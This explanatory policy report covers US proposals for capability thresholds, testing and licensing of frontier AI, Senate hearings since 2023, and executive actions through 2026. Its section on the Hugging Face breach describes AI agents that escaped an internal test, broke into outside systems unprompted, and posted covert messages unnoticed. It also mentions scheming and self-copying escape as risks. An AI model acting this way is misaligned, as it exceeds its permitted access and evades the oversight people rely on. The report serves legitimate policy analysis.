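# Capability Thresholds and Licensing for Advanced AI Models: Legislative Options in the United States

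## What do a capability threshold, an evaluation and a license each do?

Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed laws that would regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models through various combinations of capability thresholds, evaluations and licenses. A capability threshold is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluation tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. A license is the government permission a company needs to train, release or operate a model.

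As of 4 December 2026, none of those proposals has become law, and no federal statute requires a developer to test an AI model before release or to hold a license for it. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that bills and discussion drafts were circulating in Congress, with no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. The AI accord that six technology executives signed with President Donald Trump in September is voluntary. The executive branch has acted under other powers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) records an executive order that called on developers to submit models for voluntary review, and export controls that forced Anthropic to remove Mythos from public access.

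### Training, release and use inside the company

The proposals concern general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer without a separate program for each task. Models at or near the limit of current ability are called frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, calls the term a "moving relative benchmark" because it covers any model that matches or exceeds the best of the day. A law needs a more fixed definition, so bills usually rely on the amount of computing used to train a model.

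A model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers, first using enormous quantities of text and other data, and then using narrower tasks and rules of conduct. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, so developers run tens of thousands of chips in parallel for weeks or months.

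A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, and can then change or withdraw the model whenever it likes. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, alter and run. No later order can recall those copies.

Before releasing a model, or sometimes instead, a company deploys it internally. Its own staff use the model, often to write code or do research on the next one. Harm can start at this stage, and a rule that applied only at release would not cover it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved an unreleased model.

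A bill's definition of deployment therefore matters a great deal. In the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, to "deploy" a model means to provide access to it outside the developer's custody, so internal use does not count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also ties deployment to third parties, but it separately requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months.

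### Three decisions

Every proposal has to settle which models the law covers, who tests them and for what, and what follows from the result.

A bill's covered models and covered developers are those that have duties under it. A compute threshold, a legal line at some amount of training compute, suits the decision about which to cover because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use. A capability threshold suits that decision less well because nobody knows whether a model can help make a pathogen until somebody tests it, and the law has to settle beforehand who must test. Capability is easier to use later, as the standard for judging a test result. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, foreign and company rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that governments disagree over key definitions and scope,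 details that have historically been significant obstacles to legislation.

A developer, a public agency or a private firm can test a model before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. The Commerce Department already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hawley and Blumenthal would set up a new program in the Department of Energy. Obernolte and Trahan would rely on private assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their bill would require a federal license for the assessors but not for the models.

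Testers also need to know which risks to test for. Much of the debate concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each bill sets its own figures. The FRONTIER Act sets them at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model's help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The U.S. Senate bill would have testers look for a much wider range of risks, including "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it, and the erosion of civil liberties and of healthy labor markets. A laboratory test can show whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus, but it is hard to see what test would reveal an effect on the labor market.

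The third decision is what should follow from an evaluation, which by itself only produces a finding. Depending on the law Congress writes, the same finding might be published, kept confidential, or used as grounds for a court order or a refusal of permission.

### From publication to prohibition

Congress does not have to write AI-specific rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* lists relying on agencies' existing authorities as one option, alongside new requirements for transparency and accountability. If Congress does legislate, the lightest requirement is that developers publish information, such as a safety plan or a report on each new model. A law can also require developers to report incidents, and the proposed deadlines vary widely. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours after it has good reason to believe a critical safety incident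 has occurred, while the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would allow 15 days.

An outside auditor may check whether a company followed its own safety plan, or may judge whether the plan was any good. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would require the first kind of audit every year for large developers. The second would apply only to the very largest, each of which must retain an IVO for ongoing assessment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

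Mandatory testing requires a company to let an outside body examine the model itself. A halt order goes further and suspends a model that the company could otherwise use without permission. Proposals differ over who may issue one. Lieu and Moran would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, which Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, under which the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. A licensing requirement means the company needs permission before it can use the model, and a ban means it cannot get permission at all. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence". Their summary, as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*,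 defines this partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities".

This ranking is based on how far the government may go against a company's wishes, but the size of the penalties can change the order. A large developer that failed to register under the FRONTIER Act would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year, which a company spending billions on AI could easily afford. Each breach of the same bill's reporting duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act could cost $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year.

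### One model under three regimes

Suppose a large company finishes training a model called Juniper in March. Its engineers start using Juniper in April, and the company plans to release it publicly in June. In May, the company's testers find that once a user gets past the safeguards, Juniper gives a novice real help in producing a dangerous virus.

The first option is a disclosure regime, similar to the reporting provisions in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The company would already have registered with the Commerce Department by filing its name, addresses and principal owners and paying a fee. Registration resembles a license because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without it, but the provision gives officials no grounds to reject a filing. The company would also have published a safety plan with risk thresholds that it chose itself. In May, it compares the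 virus finding with those thresholds. If it judges its safeguards good enough, it releases Juniper in June and publishes a report with the results of its risk assessments before the release or at the same time.

These provisions give the government one way to challenge a release. Large developers must comply with the plans they publish, and the Attorney General may seek an injunction if a release violates the developer's plan. The Attorney General would have no such case if the developer had written a plan loose enough to allow the release.

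Under mandatory testing, the government would test Juniper itself. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company's duties begin when it takes steps to start the training run, and on request it must give the Energy Department the code, the training data and the weights. Expert teams then attack the safeguards as a sophisticated adversary would. If they find what the company found, they write a formal report identifying the risk, and the program recommends precautions. The bill forbids release by any company that stays out of the program or withholds material, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, but it sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release Juniper despite the report. Congress could add a pass mark, but release would then depend on a government finding, and the testing mandate would be close to a license.

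Under licensing, Juniper could not be released until the agency approved it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a regime of this kind. The virus finding would give the agency a reason to refuse, or perhaps to approve release from the company's own servers and forbid publication of the weights. The agency would not have to prove an emergency. Leaving the application unanswered would keep Juniper off the market just as a refusal would, even if the May tests had found nothing. With halt orders, the model stays in use until the government acts. A slow or understaffed agency will therefore tend to let dangerous models through if it has only halt orders, and to hold up harmless ones if it issues licenses.

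In all three stories, Juniper has been running inside the company since April. A license would cover that internal use only if it applied to training or operation as well as release. Some proposals would apply earlier, to the company itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter to operate, and high-risk systems would also need approval before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

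Timing matters most for open weights. If the government learns of Juniper's virus problem in July, a halt order can still take the model out of use if the company offers it from its own servers. The order can't do that if the company published the weights in June, because the company no longer controls the copies.

### Frameworks, drafts, bills and laws

Some proposals in Congress are bills, while others are frameworks, which state aims but have no legal text. Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework in September 2023 that called for licensing by an independent oversight body. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped for a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of that year. The bill that the two senators introduced in 2025 would mandate testing and leave licensing as a subject for later recommendations to Congress.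 Jayapal's charter plan is also a framework, and it does not yet define "AI company".

A discussion draft is the full text of a bill that its sponsors have published for comment but not introduced. One example is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced as H.R. 9925 and referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The text of an introduced bill can still change. By 1 December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

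A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each chamber override a veto. If that does not happen by the end of the two-year Congress, the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again. The current Congress ends in January 2027. A federal law can also displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. It can set a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three most serious current bills and drafts would preempt stronger state laws.

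Even then, some duties would start late. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give officials 180 days after enactment to write the rules for licensing IVOs. The very largest developers would not have to retain an IVO until at least a year after the first one able to do the work is licensed.

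## What have witnesses and senators proposed in Senate hearings since 2023?

Senators have questioned witnesses about licensing, testing and liability for advanced AI in at least seven public hearings since May 2023. In the first hearing, participants discussed licenses, pre-release tests, outside audits and the power to recall a model. They also discussed a question about compute and capability but did not settle it.

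That hearing took place on 16 May 2023 before the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which Blumenthal chaired and where Hawley was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the technology's reliability. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal opened with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice by software trained on his floor speeches. Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to plead for regulation.

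### Altman's licensing agency and IBM's objection

Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) made a slightly softer request for "licensing or registration". The difference matters because an agency can refuse a license, while a registration may be no more than a filing.

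Altman described his proposal more fully when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness what rules they would make if the choice were theirs. Altman said he would form a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. He would write safety standards around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

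Senator Lindsey Graham had already compared AI licensing to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He thought the threat of losing a license, and with it the business, would keep developers careful. Altman agreed that an agency should have the power to revoke licenses.

Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman answered that he had future systems in mind, not the models available at the time, and that the license would matter as developers approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

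Montgomery said IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define the highest-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and for high-risk uses they would also have to assess the system's effects and test it for bias. She said the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, was consistent with this approach. When Graham asked her whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, she said she didn't think so, but she accepted that some tools might need a license.

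Two senators identified weaknesses in IBM's case. Montgomery had argued that existing regulators could already act in their own fields, but she agreed when Senator Chris Coons replied that they lacked the money and many of the legal powers to do so. Hirono observed that a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud, so a rule based on use would have to distinguish between those requests. Later, under friendly questioning from Senator Cory Booker, Montgomery accepted that one could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

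IBM's approach works best where the harm depends on the setting, as with a biased hiring tool, because the government can regulate the employer. It works much less well for a general model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the developer cannot know at release which users will try, and a terrorist would ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment.

Marcus proposed a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs. The developer would present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it. After release, a monitoring agency could recall the product. He based his threshold on the number of users. He worried about systems reaching 100 million people without any external review, and thought that a release to one million or ten million might expose problems early enough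 to act.

### Compute or capability

Senator Jon Ossoff told the witnesses that any law would need to define what it regulated, and asked Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman described two ways to decide which systems would need a license.

Altman said the easiest way to decide which models to regulate would be a compute threshold, though he was not sure it was the best. He said the threshold would have to change and could go up or down. It would go down as engineers discovered more efficient algorithms. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a better training method then produces an equally capable model with a quarter of the compute. The new model would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations and would not be covered, although it would be just as dangerous as a model that was. Altman gave no reason for raising the threshold, but one would be that experience had shown models just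 above it to be harmless.

Altman would have preferred to set the licensing threshold by capability, which he called harder but more accurate. Congress would choose which capabilities require a license. Less capable models would fall under a different framework, so that open-source developers, individual researchers and start-ups could continue their work. When Senator Ossoff asked which capabilities he had in mind, Altman wanted to follow up later with a more considered answer, but when pushed he gave two examples: a model that can persuade or manipulate people to change their behavior or beliefs, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

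The persuasion example shows how hard it is to write such a threshold. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had cited an unpublished paper reporting that opinionated language models change their users' views. If that finding was right, models already on the market had crossed the threshold, although Altman had told Hirono that the license he proposed was not meant for them. A workable threshold would have to specify how much persuasion counts, who is being persuaded, and what the model is compared with. The biological example needs similar detail, since a search engine or a textbook can also help a biologist, but there the threshold could at least be based on a comparison of what people achieve with and without the model.

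Ossoff also asked whether Congress should ban a capability itself or only its use. Altman said it should do both, with limits on what a deployed model can do and on what it actually does.

In his written testimony, Altman asked the government to bring together a broad range of experts and organizations to develop and regularly update safety standards and evaluation requirements for licensed or registered systems. He was less specific about numbers and did not say who would make the final decision on the threshold.

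### Doubts about an agency

Senator Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and needed an agency to do so, and he asked what could go wrong with one. Altman said that it could slow American companies enough for China or another country to move ahead, and that it could impose requirements on small companies that only a firm like OpenAI could meet. He wanted regulators to focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which the rules keep out small competitors but change little for large companies.

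Blumenthal, who had been attorney general of Connecticut for 20 years, said that Congress could create ten agencies, but companies would outmaneuver them unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. His concern matters more for capability thresholds than for compute thresholds. An official can check a compute figure from records of chips and running time, but someone has to design, run and interpret a test of a model's biological skill.

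Hawley expected an agency to end up under the control of the companies it regulated. He proposed a federal right for people harmed by AI to sue, individually or as a class, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he thought that existing law left gaps and that lawsuits were too slow, since they can last a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful by itself.

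With liability, Congress would not need to decide in advance how capable a model must be before the law applies, because courts would judge whether a product caused harm. But the victim has to connect the injury to the model, which is fairly easy when a chatbot gives bad medical advice and perhaps impossible when someone used a chatbot months earlier to plan an attack.

The witnesses also discussed a pause. Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He told Hawley that he would hold back deployment until developers had good safety cases. Altman opposed a pause of fixed length and instead emphasized audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He had also told Kennedy that the tests should come before deployment, so he proposed checks at more than one stage that day. Booker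 thought the discussion was academic because no body could enforce a pause.

### From July 2023 to September 2024

The subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023 to hear Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) emphasized the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists to study what models could contribute, and he extrapolated that within two to three years models might fill in the missing steps that kept most people from carrying out a large attack. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and by national security experts in government. He thought the science of testing was in its infancy and that Congress should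 fund it.

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, said he studies the problem of control, or how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He proposed rules based on a system's behavior. A system that broke into other computers or copied itself would trigger a mandatory kill switch, and developers would have to withdraw from the market any system that broke the rules. Regulators could apply such rules without estimating a model's general ability, but the rules would take effect only after the forbidden act had begun.

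In the same hearing, Bengio said the danger depends on who has access to a system, whether its goals match its makers' intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. Of these, training compute is at best a guide to capability. Two models trained with the same compute could pose very different risks if one answers questions on its developer's servers and the other can send money, run code and order laboratory supplies.

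The subcommittee held a hearing on 12 September 2023, just after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their licensing framework. *Transcript* (Miller, 2023) contains the full exchanges. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, supported licensing for advanced models and called for safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less supportive. He argued that so many countries and companies could develop AI that no single chokepoint controlled it. He preferred requirements that varied with the risk of the application, a position closer to IBM's than to OpenAI's. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought that transparency and bias checks would be half measures unless lawmakers also set firm limits on what companies may build and do.

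Dally's objection is weaker against a license confined to the most expensive models than against one that tries to control the whole technology. Altman had told senators in May that only a small number of companies could train true frontier models, and that the limited supply of chips gave the United States leverage over international standards.

A day after that hearing, much of the Senate's work on AI moved behind closed doors, when Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began a series of nine "AI Insight Forums." Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators there, and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. They are not neutral, since they had objected to the format before the forums began, but their complaint about the record matters because the public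 transcripts may leave out some of what shaped senators' views.

Congress had still not passed a licensing law when the Judiciary subcommittee heard from former laboratory staff on 17 September 2024. Blumenthal again listed a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development among his framework's principles, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced systems. A license required only at release would come too late to prevent such a theft. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recommended transparency rules, independent audits, better research on measurement and whistleblower protections.

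### Altman's change of position

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified again, before the Commerce Committee, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and senators wanted to know how the United States could win a global race in AI. According to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025), Altman said that requiring government approval of models before release would be "disastrous".

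In 2023, Sam Altman said yes when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the tools Altman was creating should be licensed. Altman also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment. Both proposals amount to requiring approval before release, which he opposed in 2025.

Altman's 2025 testimony was partly consistent with his 2023 testimony. He had already warned Welch in 2023 that an agency might let China pull ahead, and he had proposed licensing only systems more powerful than those of the day. But models had become more capable by 2025, so the systems he had wanted to license were closer, which makes his change of position harder to explain. He went from treating competition with China as a danger to manage when designing an agency to treating it as a reason to have no approval requirement at all.

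Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, linked the reversal to senators' shift from asking how to rein AI in, as they had in 2023, to asking how to build it out under Trump. Thezvi accused Altman of opposing all meaningful regulation. But calling approval before release "disastrous" does not prove this, because a company can oppose such approval while accepting audits, incident reports or published safety plans.

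Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who leads the Commerce Committee's majority, went further than Altman at a hearing described by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treating even testing regimes as unnecessary at best. He called government guidance "something out of Orwell" and blamed an earlier executive order for inspiring state proposals that would burden start-ups with audits and certifications. Changing the threshold would do little to satisfy a senator with that view, since he objects to the requirements that apply above it.

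### The Hugging Face breach

Most of the dangers that witnesses had described were predictions until OpenAI models breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The models had escaped their testing environment, and nobody had told them to break in, according to an August letter from senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the breach involved hundreds of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of actions on their own.

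On 23 July, a White House official said that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the OpenAI incident, and House members were already proposing halt orders and security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that Hawley later opened an investigation.

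On 9 September, Blumenthal sent OpenAI written questions (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment, because *Time* had quoted an OpenAI employee as suggesting that related incidents had been going on internally for a while. He also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks, and whether it had restricted what two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, could see in their independent audit. These were a senator's questions and not findings, but the last one raises a problem for any law that relies on outside testers, because the quality of an audit depends on the auditor's access.

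The breach also provides a real case for checking the 2023 proposals. Marcus's threshold of 100 million users would not have applied, because it concerned public release and the harm began in an internal test. Altman's original license also covered development, so it could have set conditions on how OpenAI ran the test. Russell's rule about systems that break into other computers describes the event almost exactly, although a kill switch would have helped only if somebody noticed in time. Testing a model's ability to attack networks may give it the chance to attack one, so a law that requires such tests also needs rules for containing them.

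### Self-certification and "morally bound" companies

On 30 July 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on telecommunications networks and AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, asked Asad Ramzanali who should test AI models. Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026), he describes testing before deployment as the government's role because the government employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts and runs the national laboratories. He said that voluntary self-certification by companies did not match the scale of the problem, and that no other field answered massive safety concerns with paperwork. Cantwell said that self-certification had not worked in aviation.

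Ramzanali's argument about expertise is convincing for weapons risks, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret and a private tester may not be allowed to see it. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, since the AI companies and outside research groups have strong specialists of their own.

Ramzanali did not present testing models as sufficient, since critical infrastructure would also need hardening. For biological threats, he asked senators to consider every step between a model's advice and an attack, including access to biological agents and to cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. If government can intervene at other steps, a model's ability to give dangerous advice does not by itself show how likely an attack is. Ramzanali and Cantwell also discussed international rules, which he called the hardest part, and she suggested studying how nuclear non-proliferation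 regimes had worked. Neither said in their exchange what should happen to a model that fails a government test.

Two months later, on 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" in the Disaster Management subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, testified that agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. He said agents do so much work so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He urged the government and the companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave.

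Painter's request for incident reporting was modest compared with the licensing agency proposed in 2023, but the stronger proposals depend on it. Without incident reports, an agency choosing a threshold has little evidence of which models cause problems. Several senators supported him.

Hawley returned to an idea he had raised in 2023, that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers and pay when a faulty product hurts people. By then he had also backed the 2023 licensing framework and the 2025 testing bill, so he evidently did not see lawsuits as a substitute for government oversight. In the Hugging Face case, a liability claim would have had a known victim and a known developer. But the harms that worry Amodei and Cantwell most, such as an engineered pandemic, would leave far more victims than any company could compensate.

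At the hearing, Blumenthal attacked the voluntary White House accord that technology executives had signed the day before. Trump's side had called it "morally binding", and Blumenthal said that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Senator Andy Kim also thought voluntary measures were too weak to protect critical infrastructure. Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

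The Senate's most prominent AI hearing since then concerned chips. On 3 December the Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy and whether it had helped powerful chips reach China. According to the Associated Press, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang's conduct showed why technology executives could not be trusted to police themselves and why Congress had an obligation to legislate.

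Democrats will control the Senate's committees from January. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI when he challenged Schumer for the party's leadership. Schumer won on 1 December and, according to Lau and colleagues, has not said whether he supports such a committee. Jurisdiction over AI remains divided among committees, including the Judiciary, Commerce, Homeland Security and Banking panels that have held these hearings.

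## What has the executive branch done without a statute?

Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both regulated advanced AI models with powers that Congress granted for other purposes. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report on their largest models. Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office, but in June 2026 his Commerce Department used export controls to cut off users' access to two Anthropic models for more than two weeks.

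### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights against theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order used compute as a rough guide to capability, at a time when the most capable models also took the most compute to train.

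The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a small specialized model might still help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days at full speed.

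Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies about the industries that national defense depends on. That power suited a reporting duty but offered no obvious basis for blocking a model's release. Biden did not try to use it for that, so a developer could still have released a model after reporting alarming test results.

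In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Biden's order declared a policy of "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". To develop them, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so a company that withheld a model faced no legal penalty.

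In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. The word "safety" disappeared from the name, but the testing went on.

In other respects, the new administration moved away from Biden's approach. CSIS traces the change through an AI Action Plan in July 2025, an executive order that December, and legislative recommendations to Congress in March 2026. All three were part of an effort to remove perceived obstacles to innovation, including regulation the administration considered burdensome. The March recommendations imposed no new duties on developers or agencies.

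### The order of 2 June 2026

By the spring of 2026 the administration was worried about models that could find and exploit flaws in software. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders.

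The narrower order that he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a capability threshold. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers within 60 days, or by 1 August according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

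Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no period between this limited release and the public one.

Biden's thresholds used compute figures that developers could calculate themselves, while the NSA's depends on a secret test. Publishing a test of hacking skill could reveal what the government knows about attacking networks, but keeping it secret prevents Congress and outside researchers from judging whether the threshold is set correctly. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology would not be covered.

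Trump's order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used some of that authority.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

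On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong protections against misuse, and released Mythos 5, which had fewer protections, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone.

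The government used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies, usually about specific customers in China, but had never issued one this broad. Officials could also send it quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not received, and did not need, the review by other departments that an ordinary license application gets (S&P Global (2026)).

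The letter's legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that the department cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nationals of every foreign country and named no military use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and seems a better fit, but both provisions require an export.

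The export rules count a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The department's best reply is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, but the rules do not count handing over the runnable version as an export of this kind. The comparison is fair, though it is weaker if distillation works much better than reverse engineering, and Anthropic itself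 has warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation to copy its models.

Rozenshtein (2026) was less critical of the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have little left to decide.

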